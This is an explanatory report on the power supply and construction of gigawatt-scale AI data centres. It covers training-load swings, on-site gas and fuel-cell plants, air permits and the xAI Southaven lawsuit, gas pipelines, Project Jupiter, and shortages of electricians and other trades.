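An off-grid plant with 2,000 MW of generators running might store 4,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in their spinning parts, equal to two seconds of full output. If the computers suddenly drew 200 MW more, the frequency would start to fall from 60 Hz at 1.5 Hz per second and would pass 59.4 Hz in less than half a second. On the Texas grid, protective breakers begin to act if the frequency stays below that level for nine minutes. After the same jump in demand, the frequency of a grid with 250,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy would fall about 60 times more slowly, and its operators would hardly notice.

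AI training produces such jumps all the time, for reasons described in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025). Power rises while the GPUs multiply matrices and dips while they exchange results. It can fall almost to zero when they save the training progress, and a network fault can leave the whole cluster idle for several seconds. Meta reported that power swung by tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 model on a cluster of 24,000 GPUs with only about 30 MW of IT load.

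At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Holbrook and colleagues say such swings can twist a turbine's shaft back and forth and shorten its life, and that xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries in response. NVIDIA's newer racks contain capacitors, but these are far too small to cover a pause of several seconds.

Owners can absorb the longer swings in several ways:

- Batteries charge when the load falls and discharge when it rises. Meta's 350 MW plant at Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 339 MW of batteries, enough to replace nearly the whole plant for two hours.
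- Flywheels store energy in a heavy spinning wheel and can release it for 5 to 30 seconds.
- A synchronous condenser is a large machine that spins freely in step with the current. It adds inertia and steadies the voltage, but holds only seconds' worth of energy.
- Software can give idle GPUs pointless calculations to keep their power draw steady. At a gigawatt site, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

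Batteries can also make short circuits harder to detect. A circuit breaker detects a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics in batteries, solar plants and fuel cells limit the surge to between 1.2 and 2 times. Ordinary breakers may therefore miss the fault on a site that relies on these alone. Synchronous condensers can supply the missing current. In one Texas grid study, they would have cost $10 million to $20 million for a gigawatt site, a tiny fraction of the price of a power plant.

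Bloom says its fuel cells can follow a changing load without extra equipment, but Holbrook and colleagues report that Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it very quickly. They estimate from conversations with suppliers that the 2.45 GW plant in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation they know of has 58 MW.

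### Why buyers accept dearer power

An off-grid power plant for 1 GW of IT load typically costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook and colleagues. That figure is plausible. At Shackelford's ratio, this load needs 1.64 GW of generators, which would have cost about $3 billion at late-2025 prices. Large batteries, later price rises or the use of fuel cells could account for the rest.

They compare this cost with revenue of up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt from selling access to AI models, at a gross margin above 90%. On those figures, the plant would pay for itself in less than three weeks.

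The revenue figure of $100 billion a year per gigawatt is far too high for an average data centre. Epoch AI put the world's AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, which at that rate would bring in $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the American economy. Much of that capacity trains models or serves people who pay nothing. The figure can apply only to servers that are busy with paying customers all day at full prices.

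Rental contracts are a safer guide because they show a price that an informed buyer has accepted, although an AI company that rents computers hopes to earn more than it pays for them. Thomas notes that Microsoft agreed in September 2025 to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in New Jersey, or $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt. Pandey and colleagues used $10–12 billion for the same kind of business.

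At that price, the value of getting power earlier depends on whether the owner already has the chips. If the chips are sitting in a warehouse, each month of waiting costs nearly $1 billion per gigawatt, and the power plant is worth buying if it saves five or six months.

An owner who can still delay buying the chips loses much less by waiting. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, spread over five years, the site costs about $7.6 billion a year. That leaves $4 billion of the yearly revenue, before fuel and staff, so the plant would have to bring the opening forward by about 15 months to cover its cost. A developer facing a wait of several years for the grid would still gain from building the plant, especially since the generators can later serve as backup or be sold, but one who expects a connection within a year might do better to wait.

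Compared with these sums, the extra $100 million or so a year that a less efficient gigawatt plant spends on fuel matters little.

Some buyers also save money by accepting more interruptions. A training run can restart from its last saved point after a power cut, whereas customers notice at once if a chatbot stops answering. Microsoft chose a site in Atlanta with a dependable grid supply and left out backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies for its GPUs. Holbrook and colleagues see a wider trend towards less redundancy, which would mean sites need fewer spare engines.

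### Worn and untested machines

Thomas warns that manufacturers designed few of these generators to run almost continuously for years. Aurora Tenorio of Wood Mackenzie told Reuters that overhauled turbines can have unclear maintenance records, little life left and weak long-term support. She also questioned how well converted jet engines would withstand continuous use. Utilities have mostly used aeroderivative turbines to cover short peaks in demand.

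Gas engines have a long record, but not in such numbers. If each engine needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, a plant with 503 of them would need about six services a day. Jenbacher engines can need major work after 60,000 or 80,000 hours, so if each ran 8,000 hours a year, the plant would average 50 to 67 major overhauls a year. If the engines all start work at the same time, these overhauls could bunch up after seven to ten years. The data centre will therefore need a permanent staff of mechanics and a large store of parts.

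New manufacturers are the least certain source of power. Boom Supersonic is adapting its airliner engine into a 42 MW turbine called Superpower. In December 2025 Crusoe ordered 29 for $1.25 billion, or about $1,000 per kilowatt before installation. *Boom Supersonic raises $300M to build natural gas turbines* puts the likely installed cost at over $2,000 per kilowatt, which is expensive for a turbine with a target efficiency of 39%.

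The deal ended in September 2026. Cadena 3's *Crusoe abandona un plan de $1.25B para usar turbinas Boom* reports that Boom's chief executive, Blake Scholl, said turbines were no longer part of Crusoe's near-term plans for primary power. That can't be the full explanation, because Crusoe is building a 900 MW data centre for Microsoft in Abilene that will run on gas turbines at the site, according to the same report. Crusoe may have found enough turbines elsewhere, including the 13 from PROENERGY.

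Boom says it has other customers and still aims to deliver its first turbines in mid-2027. It fired the core of the engine for the first time on 21 November 2026, in a deliberately short run that worked on the second attempt. It expects to test the complete engine around the middle of 2027, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core, but AI gets the first ride* (2026). That would leave almost no time to fix a fault before the first deliveries. CBS News' *Colorado aerospace company thinks it has solution for growing energy crisis* reported that the company said in October it needed to hire 500 people.

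The blade shortage also affects Boom, which is developing its own foundry for single-crystal blades and vanes. Boom is using a digital process that needs no metal dies and expects to ship the first parts in 2027 (Boom Supersonic, 2026). That date looks early compared with Jefferies' four-year estimate for SpaceX's foundry.

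## Air permits and gas pipelines for on-site plants

A developer who has found enough generators still needs an air permit to run them and a supply of gas. State or local regulators issue most of these permits, under rules set largely by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The gas usually arrives through a new branch pipeline, which needs separate approvals.

### Minor and major permits

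Regulators classify a plant by its potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant it would release in a year of running at full output. For gas plants, the most important pollutants are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form in hot flames and contribute to smog. Holbrook and colleagues give two main thresholds from the federal regulations. A plant that could emit 100 US tons (of 2,000 pounds each) a year of any one pollutant needs a federal operating permit, known as a Title V permit. At 250 tons, it also needs a major-source review before construction.

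| Permit | Potential emissions | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor permit | Below every major threshold | State rules, with modelling in some cases | At least 30 days of public comment, otherwise varies by state |
| Major-source review | 250 tons, or 100 for combined cycle | Best available controls, air-quality modelling, usually a year of monitoring data | Decision due within a year of a complete application |
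| Major review where the air already fails a federal standard | 100 tons, falling to 10 in the smoggiest areas | Strictest achievable controls, plus paid cuts at other polluters nearby | — |
| Title V operating permit | 100 tons | Monitoring, reports and fees | Application due within a year of starting up |

No national data show how long major reviews take in practice. If a developer first had to collect a year of monitoring data and then waited the full year for a decision, the process would take two years. Minor permits can be much quicker. Texas, for example, approved a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in 26 days and charged a $900 fee.

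Developers can sometimes avoid a major review by accepting an enforceable limit on fuel or running hours. A plant that could emit 500 tons a year would fall below 250 if it ran less than half the time. This works well for backup generators but less well for a plant that must power a data centre day and night. If the owner later wants a higher limit, the plant must go through the full review as if it were new.

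The major-source threshold is lower in areas with serious smog, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons for NOx. According to Thomas, Ohio created a 45-day approval process in 2025, with no public hearing, for generators that serve a site directly.

### The January 2026 turbine rule

EPA also limits the NOx in each turbine's exhaust, whichever permit the plant has. The limits below, in parts per million (ppm), come from EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) and apply to new turbines that burn natural gas. EPA defines a turbine's size by the heat in the fuel it burns, and the line between medium and large is equivalent to about 95 MW of electricity at 38% efficiency.

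| Turbine | Use over a year | NOx limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Above 45% of the maximum | 5 ppm |
| Large | 45% or less | 9 or 25 ppm, depending on efficiency |
| Medium | Above 45% | 15 ppm |
| Medium | 45% or less | 25 ppm |
| Small | Any | 25 ppm |
| Temporary, small or medium | Up to 24 months on site | 25 ppm |

EPA based the 5 ppm limit on selective catalytic reduction (SCR). An SCR system sprays ammonia into the exhaust, and a catalyst helps the ammonia turn NOx into nitrogen and water. EPA based the other limits on combustion controls alone, which keep the flame cooler.

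The aeroderivative and industrial turbines that data centres mostly buy count as medium-sized, so this rule does not require them to have SCR, though a major-source review still might. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* (2026) calls the final rule significantly less stringent than EPA's 2024 proposal.

The temporary category reduces monitoring and paperwork, but it doesn't remove the need for a construction permit. An owner cannot extend temporary status beyond 24 months by swapping one temporary turbine for another. The rule also exempts portable turbines that EPA regulates as mobile engines. As of May 2026, EPA had not yet defined such turbines, according to Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026).

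### How much NOx a 1 GW plant could emit

Suppose a 1 GW simple-cycle plant runs at full output all year with an efficiency of 40%. It burns gas containing about 75 million million British thermal units (MMBtu) of heat. By the standard conversion for gas turbines, each ppm of NOx in the exhaust corresponds to about 0.00368 pounds per MMBtu:

Tons of NOx a year = ppm × 0.00368 × 75,000,000 / 2,000 = 138 × ppm

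| Exhaust | NOx from 1 GW | Compared with 250 tons | Largest plant below 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ppm, no SCR | 3,450 tons | 14 times | 70 MW |
| 15 ppm, no SCR | 2,070 tons | 8 times | 120 MW |
| 5 ppm, with SCR | 690 tons | 2.8 times | 360 MW |

Even with SCR at 5 ppm, a gigawatt of turbines would emit well over the threshold for a major review. The exhaust would have to stay below 1.8 ppm to avoid one. A combined-cycle plant burns a third less gas, so it would emit about 460 tons at 5 ppm, but its threshold is only 100 tons. Holbrook and colleagues use a rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour for a plant with controls, which gives about 970 tons for a gigawatt.

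AI training can make emission limits harder to meet because the computers' power demand can drop suddenly. Low-NOx burners work properly only above roughly half of a turbine's rated load, or about 35% with upgrades. If a drop in demand pushes the turbines below that level, emissions jump, and the permit application has to allow for this.

### xAI moves from Memphis to Southaven

At Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI ran up to 35 turbines that the civil rights group NAACP said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

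For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant is on a former power station site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. This location made the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) responsible for the air permit instead of Shelby County, Tennessee. MDEQ told xAI that turbines on trailers needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year, because they were "mobile" and "temporary".

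xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025, with at least 495 MW of capacity, according to the NAACP's complaint. It had 57 by June 2026, Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported, and 69 by October.

The complaint estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. That is 3,430 tons per gigawatt, nearly the same as the result above for turbines at 25 ppm without SCR. The NAACP has since raised its estimate for the plant to more than 5,000 tons. Both estimates are for potential emissions, and actual emissions would be lower if some turbines stood idle.

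The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the legal organisations representing the NAACP. Residents say a constant drone disturbs their sleep, and they worry about breathing the exhaust. Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with dread* (2026) reported that one resident told regulators neighbours had moved away because of the noise. The NAACP links the pollutants to asthma, heart disease and cancer.

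On 10 March 2026 Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved xAI's permanent 1.2 GW plant of 41 gas turbines in Southaven. The permit requires pollution controls and modelling of the plant's effect on local air. xAI representative Brent Mayo said it went "above and beyond what is required by law", according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. Residents had unanimously opposed the permit at a hearing three weeks earlier.

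MDEQ had sent EPA its first draft only on 22 December, eleven weeks before the vote. In the email, an official wrote that upper management wanted the permit ready for public notice by mid-January. In a separate appeal against the permit, the NAACP argues that greater Memphis fails the federal smog standard and that MDEQ should therefore have made xAI pay for offsetting cuts in pollution nearby.

### The lawsuit over the temporary turbines

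The NAACP sued xAI and its affiliate MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose fines. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down before a full trial.

xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and that the NAACP had no right to sue. The Justice Department also asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data centre a matter of "paramount national security". It said that permits were Mississippi's responsibility and that the state had decided none was necessary.

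Judge Debra Brown rejected both requests in October. On the 19th she allowed the federal government to join the case but not to end it, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On the 30th she ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. MDEQ said that it was not a party to the case and the order did not bind it, but that it would make sure its policies complied with the law once the case ended.

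On 30 November, the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The October rulings did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, and the injunction request was still pending at the end of that month.

An injunction would cost xAI far more than fines. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* puts the maximum penalty at about €107,000 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a violation, the fines would total €7.4 million a day, well below the roughly $20 million a day that a site like Colossus 2 loses when idle. The company also faces penalties for starting construction in Southaven without stormwater permits. It told investors these could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without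 water permits, Mississippi alleges*, which is about what such a site loses in seven idle hours.

xAI plans to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, as the permanent plant replaces them. But the permanent turbines are late, so MDEQ has let some of the temporary ones run for five months beyond the original twelve.

### Getting gas to the site

A 1 GW simple-cycle plant at 40% efficiency burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, while a combined-cycle plant of the same size would burn about 135 million. A site with 1 GW of IT load and a peak PUE of 1.4 would need 280 million on its hottest days if it used simple-cycle turbines.

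The United States has plenty of gas, but few sites have a large enough pipeline. Developers usually need a lateral, a branch that connects the site to a main pipeline. In Louisiana, the pipeline company Energy Transfer is building a 13.2-mile, 36-inch lateral to supply a utility's new power plants, which will serve a Meta data centre. It will be able to carry a billion cubic feet a day, enough for five 1 GW simple-cycle plants. At similar pressures, a pipe's capacity is roughly proportional to its diameter to the power of 2.5, so a 20-inch lateral could carry about 230 million cubic feet a day, enough for one such plant.

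The approval a lateral needs depends on its route. FERC, the federal energy regulator, reviews interstate pipelines. The Louisiana project is due to take 19 months from its FERC application to first service, even though it needs no new compressors. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, gives the main approval for pipelines within Texas. Developers there increasingly build their own pipelines. One has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, a small sum compared with the cost of a large power plant.

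Securing land access can be harder than covering the cost of the pipeline. In Texas, the builder of a purely private lateral cannot take land by eminent domain, so one landowner who refuses to sell access can force a new route. River crossings may also need federal permits.

The developer then needs a firm transport contract, which reserves a set amount of pipeline capacity each day. With a cheaper interruptible contract, the pipeline company can cut deliveries when demand is high, often in the same cold weather that strains the grid. Outsiders can also use gas contracts to help judge whether a project is serious. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators, but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW. Its developer may sign more contracts later or never build the rest.

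Until a pipeline is ready, companies such as VoltaGrid can deliver compressed natural gas by truck. If each trailer carried 400,000 cubic feet, a 50 MW plant would need 25 deliveries a day, which is manageable. A 1 GW plant would need 500, or about one every three minutes. Trucks can therefore supply enough gas to power the first computers at a large site, but not the whole campus.

### Project Jupiter

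Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a campus with 1.3 GW of IT load for OpenAI, near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico. The developers applied for air permits in November 2025 for two separate gas plants, East and West. The West plant alone would have had 54 turbines and about 1,677 MW.

The developers proposed to keep each plant just below the 250-ton threshold by limiting its operation. The East plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but the application capped it at 248.9. New Mexico's Environment Department said it could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold, so the developers lowered both caps to 245 tons. Together the plants could still have emitted 490 tons, nearly twice the threshold for a single source.

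After receiving more than 7,000 public comments, the department decided to hold a hearing. The developers withdrew both applications on 27 April 2026 and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which they expected to emit about 37 tons of NOx a year. The cloud company Nebius also switched to fuel cells after it had trouble getting an air permit for gas engines in New Jersey.

The new design solved the NOx problem, but the dispute continued. In August the state Supreme Court halted the permit process. It lifted the halt unanimously in September and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

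In October Oracle changed the design again, adding a cap on the fuel cells' output that it said would cut emissions by 35%. The department's lawyers complained that the late changes left the application "not ready for primetime". Ashraf reported in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* that the developer gave up its right to a decision by 23 November rather than risk a refusal. The state and the developer also asked to cancel a hearing planned for 7 December, with no new date for completing the review, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

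Fuel cells still need gas, and at full output 2.45 GW of them would use roughly 350 to 400 million cubic feet a day, far too much to deliver by truck. Thomas reports that New Mexico blocked a planned pipeline for the site earlier in 2026. The pipeline company, Transwestern, was due to begin deliveries on 15 August but had no approved route by then. It now aims to begin on 1 February 2027.

In September, Holbrook and colleagues thought that date unlikely because FERC had never approved a comparable project fast enough to meet it. They expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. They made that forecast before the latest permit delay, so the air permit may now hold up the plant longer than the pipeline does.

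Critics also object to the project's water use and to how officials approved it. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center has sued Doña Ana County over the meeting at which commissioners approved $165 billion in bonds for the campus. Oracle says the law center's critical report repeats the claims of groups that are suing the project, and that the public permit process lets everyone be heard, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026).

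Building the data centre does not require the air permit, so Oracle has continued to put up buildings that have no power. Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who takes office in the new year, has promised to pause large data centre development on her first day.

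## The skilled trades that build data centres

Permit and pipeline problems delay a site's power supply, while a shortage of skilled workers can delay both the data centre and its power plant. Electricians do the largest share of the work, and each takes four or five years to train.

### Who does what, and when

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, a SemiAnalysis report (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), estimates that a conventional 50 MW data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, not counting permits. The table gives the report's estimate for each stage.

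| Stage | Time | Main trades | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundworks | 4–6 months | Equipment operators, concrete workers | Levelling land, burying pipes and conduits, pouring foundations |
| Structure and shell | 2.5–4.5 months | Ironworkers, crane operators, roofers | Raising the frame, walls and roof |
| Electrical and mechanical fit-out | 7–11 months | Electricians, pipefitters, welders | Installing power and cooling equipment and connecting it |
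| Commissioning | 3–8 months | Commissioning engineers, controls technicians | Starting and testing every system |

On a large campus, these stages overlap from one hall to the next. At OpenAI's Abilene site, a crew that finished data hall A moved to hall C while another moved from B to D, according to *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* in the construction trade magazine ENR. Each hall took about ten months to build and switch on.

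Controls technicians connect the sensors, valves and breakers to the computers that run the building. Commissioning engineers then check that everything works, usually in five steps:

1. The manufacturer runs each unit on its own at the factory.
2. Inspectors check that the unit has arrived undamaged and that crews have installed it correctly.
3. Technicians start each machine and check every sensor and control signal.
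4. Engineers test each complete system, such as a cooling loop.
5. They run all the systems together and cause failures on purpose, for example by cutting the main power supply.

The third step is usually the slowest at a large site, because hundreds of power distribution units can each report dozens or hundreds of values. If 500 units each reported 100 values and checking each value took five minutes, 20 technicians working 50 hours a week would need about four weeks.

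### Why electricians and pipefitters are so important

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that the fit-out of an AI data hall takes about 12,000 hours of site labour per megawatt, and that electricians work 30–40% of all the hours on a data centre project. Each Abilene building holds 100 MW of computers in 474,000 square feet, or more than 200 watts per square foot. Power reaches the racks through many separate circuits, and for each one electricians fix supports, pull heavy cable, join the ends, tighten the connections to a set torque and test the insulation. Rushing this work is risky because a loose connection can overheat and start a fire.

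The electricians' union gives a higher figure, saying that 45–70% of a data centre's construction budget goes to electrical subcontractors, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). This is a share of spending, which can include equipment as well as labour, so it does not contradict the estimate of hours.

Liquid cooling adds work for pipefitters and welders. Pipes in an air-cooled hall can stop at large air-handling units, where fans blow cooled air to the servers, but liquid cooling requires pipes to every rack. Workers hang and join the pipes, test them under pressure and flush out dirt that could block the narrow channels in the cooling plates on the chips. Southland Brandt, the mechanical contractor at Abilene, expected to need more than 900 workers there, while the electrical contractor, Rosendin, expected up to 1,600.

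Holbrook and colleagues expect electricians' share of the hours to rise from about 30% towards 40% by 2030 "as liquid cooling adds mechanical work". This explanation is puzzling because more pipework alone would reduce the electricians' share.

### How many workers a gigawatt needs

A simple formula gives the average number of workers on a site:

Average crew = total labour hours / (hours per worker per year × years of construction)

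The total labour required is the hardest part to estimate. ENR reports that the first two Abilene buildings had taken about 2.75 million hours by May 2025, while crews were still finishing them. That is 13,750 hours per megawatt of IT load. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), an Oracle executive's reply to a press report about safety, says the whole campus had taken nearly 20 million hours by June 2026. Epoch AI puts the campus at 824 MW of IT load, which gives about 24,000 hours per megawatt.

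The later figure probably includes early work on two further buildings, while the earlier one leaves out the last months of the first two. Crews may also have worked less efficiently as the site filled up. For a campus with 1 GW of IT load, 20 million hours is a reasonable round figure.

Headcounts at Abilene suggest that workers there put in roughly 2,500 hours a year, or 50 hours a week for 50 weeks. The site had 2,785 workers in late July 2025 and up to 9,000 by June 2026. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports 7,000 in November 2025. If the crew grew steadily between those dates and everyone kept those hours, the total would be about 19.5 million hours, close to Oracle's figure.

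Completing 20 million hours of work in two years requires an average crew of 4,000. Abilene's peak crew was about 2.25 times that size. The table uses the same peak-to-average ratio and an assumed electrician share of 35%.

| 1 GW campus, 20 million hours | Two years | One year | One year, 60-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average crew | 4,000 | 8,000 | 6,700 |
| Peak crew | 9,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 |
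| Electricians at the peak | 3,200 | 6,300 | 5,300 |

Halving the schedule doubles the crew, and longer weeks offset only part of that increase. Tired people in crowded rooms also work more slowly. If each task took 10% longer, the average crew with 60-hour weeks would be 7,300 workers instead of 6,700. Adding workers can't speed up some steps much, because concrete has to harden and the final tests can't start until every system is in place.

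The assumed 35% share for electricians may be too high for Abilene's peak. Rosendin had more than 1,200 of the 2,785 workers in July 2025, or 43%. But its crew peaked at about 1,800, only a fifth of the 9,000 workers on site at the peak (Bernstein, 2026, *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*). However, other contractors may also have employed electricians, and Rosendin made much of its equipment off site.

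### The supply of electricians

The United States had 821,000 electricians in 2025, with a median wage of $30.38 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. If each worker puts in 2,500 hours a year, building a gigawatt campus takes 8,000 worker-years, about 2,800 of them from electricians. Building 10 GW a year would therefore require 28,000 electricians at any time, or 3.4% of the national total. The trade could supply that many nationally, but finding enough electricians in one place would be much harder. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, and the example campus would need 4.5% of them at its peak.

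Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a more alarming estimate of 417,000 workers for 100 GW, scaled up from an early Abilene crew of 5,000. Using the later peak of 9,000 would raise it to 750,000. Builders would need that many people only if they started all 100 GW at once, but in practice crews finish one site and move to the next.

The Bureau expects the number of electricians to grow by 75,900 between 2025 and 2035, or about 7,600 a year. It expects 72,700 openings a year, so nearly nine in ten will come from electricians retiring or changing occupation. A third of electricians are between 50 and 70, according to The Texas Tribune.

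Electricians usually train through a four- or five-year apprenticeship. Each year includes about 2,000 hours of paid work and some classroom instruction. Someone who starts at the end of 2026 will finish in 2030 or 2031, although apprentices do useful work under supervision long before then.

AIR's *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study Report* (2024) found that 32% of apprentices training to wire buildings do not complete the programme. At that rate, producing 10,000 more electricians a year would take about 14,700 more starters. The paper *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* puts the dropout rate for construction apprenticeships generally at more than 65%. Definitions also differ, and the official completion rate leaves out people who quit during the probationary period, according to the Office of Apprenticeship's *Registered Apprenticeship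 Program Completion Rates* (2026).

Construction had about 324,000 apprentices in the 2025 fiscal year, and 40,000 finished, according to a trade-association estimate in the trade magazine Contractor. Those who finished were about 12% of all apprentices, but most of the others were still partway through, so this isn't the share who eventually complete their training. Even if nobody quit, only a quarter would finish each year, assuming four-year programmes and steady intake.

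#### Licences and immigration

Most states require electricians to have a licence, which makes it harder for them to move to where the work is. In November 2025 Texas made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences. A union official told The Texas Tribune in April that it was too early to see the effect. Easier transfers can help a Texas site find workers sooner, but they don't increase the national supply of electricians.

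Immigration enforcement may reduce the supply of construction workers. About 34% of construction trade workers were born abroad, roughly double the share among all workers, though they are not necessarily undocumented, according to The Bond Buyer's *Immigration enforcement leading to project delays*. Construction was already short of workers before the Trump administration's clampdown on immigration, according to a May 2026 article in Fortune.

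Immigration raids can affect firms that agents never visit. ENR's *Increased ICE Enforcement Adds to Construction’s Labor Shortage Woes, AGC Survey Finds* describes a 2025 survey of nearly 1,400 contractors, in which only 5% reported a visit but more than a quarter reported effects such as workers staying away because of rumours. Licensed electricians are probably less exposed than labourers and concrete workers, but losing those workers could still delay the early stages of construction.

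### How to read shortage estimates

Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade group, publishes the best-known estimate. It says the construction industry needs 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. Associated Builders and Contractors' *ABC 2026 Construction Industry Workforce Shortage Model* (2026) explains the method:

Workers needed = 3,450 × growth in construction spending (in billions of dollars, after inflation) + expected retirements

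The result is the number of people the industry has to recruit, including those it would recruit in a normal year, so it does not measure how many jobs will stay empty. Most of the need in 2026 comes from retirements, according to Fortune (February 2026). The formula also covers every trade from roofing to road building, so it is of little use for estimating the need for electricians.

Estimated demand for new construction workers changes with forecast spending. It was above 500,000 in both 2023 and 2024, 439,000 in 2025 and 350,000 in 2026, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026* (2026). The 2026 figure is lower because demand for construction as a whole has weakened, but data centres continue to absorb electricians and mechanical trades, according to ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* (2026).

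Construction Owners' *Construction Workforce Crisis Deepens in 2026 Amid Labor Shortages and ICE Raids* (2026) misuses the formula when it attributes 296,700 jobs, or 85% of the industry's need, to data centres. That figure equals 3,450 jobs for every $1 billion of the $86 billion in expected spending on data centres, but ABC applies the factor only to growth in spending. If data centre spending grew by 29% to reach $86 billion, the increase would be about $19 billion and the formula would give about 67,000 jobs.

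Sherwood gave the 29% growth rate in *Written Testimony*, submitted to Congress for an association of electrical contractors. Sherwood also said the country needs 80,000 "net new" electricians every year for a decade. Taken literally, that would nearly double the number of electricians. The figure is close to the Bureau's count of yearly openings, most of which only replace people who leave.

SemiAnalysis has estimated that data centres will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. At 8,000 worker-years per gigawatt, the missing workers alone could build 36 GW in a year, more than the 30 GW of AI capacity that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. The estimate looks too high, even though SemiAnalysis may count peak crews, shorter working weeks or other kinds of data centre, and its model leaves out the labour that factory-built modules would save.

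### A shortage or a higher price?

If data centre builders can fill their crews by paying more, the labour shortage falls on other employers. Much of the evidence from Abilene fits this description. Bontigui and colleagues report that Crusoe, the site's developer, raised wages by 30% to attract workers. Rosendin told ENR in 2025 that it had not struggled to fill its crews, and it has since brought people to West Texas from 37 states.

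Local builders have lost workers as a result. Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical firm in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that he pays $20 an hour and lost five workers to data centres that pay $35. The $35 wage is only 15% above the national median, but the data centres also offer overtime and a daily allowance. With ten hours of overtime at time and a half, an electrician earning $35 an hour makes $1,925 a week, compared with $800 for a 40-hour week at Wristen's firm. A local homebuilder said his houses now take two months longer to finish.

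Data centre owners can easily afford the difference. Bontigui and colleagues put the full cost of a site electrician at about $63 an hour, including overtime and site premiums. If every worker cost that much, 20 million hours of labour would cost $1.26 billion. A 30% increase would add about $380 million, which is what a site like Colossus 2 loses if it sits idle for 19 days.

The developer QTS estimates that labour pressure has raised its construction costs by 20–30% per megawatt. That increase would account for $2.4 million to $3.4 million of a typical cost of $14.6 million per megawatt, excluding chips. This is about two to three times the entire wage bill in the example, so higher wages alone cannot explain it. QTS may also be counting delays, slower work and higher contractor profits.

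Higher pay also has limits for the industry as a whole. In Bisnow's *Developer Launches Strategy To Build Modular Workforce Housing*, Dan Ephraim of PointOne Data Centers described a Tennessee project with 400 journeymen, or fully trained tradespeople, who could otherwise have been working in Virginia or Abilene. Offering them more money moves them from one data centre to another. Higher pay can also persuade people to work longer, postpone retirement or leave other jobs. More than 100,000 electricians work in factories (6% of all electricians) or for themselves (7%). But higher pay cannot produce an experienced supervisor in a few months, and Rosendin alone assigned 180 supervisors to Abilene.

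The Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Workforce Shortages Are Leading Cause Of Project Delays* (2025) found that 92% of firms had difficulty hiring and that labour shortages had delayed projects at 45%. The figures cover all kinds of construction, and the association uses these surveys to campaign for training money and legal immigration. NCCER's *Construction Workforce Shortages Remain Acute Despite ‘Soft’ Market Conditions* (2026) reports that the association's 2026 survey found shortages still acute in a soft market and data centres straining the supply of workers.

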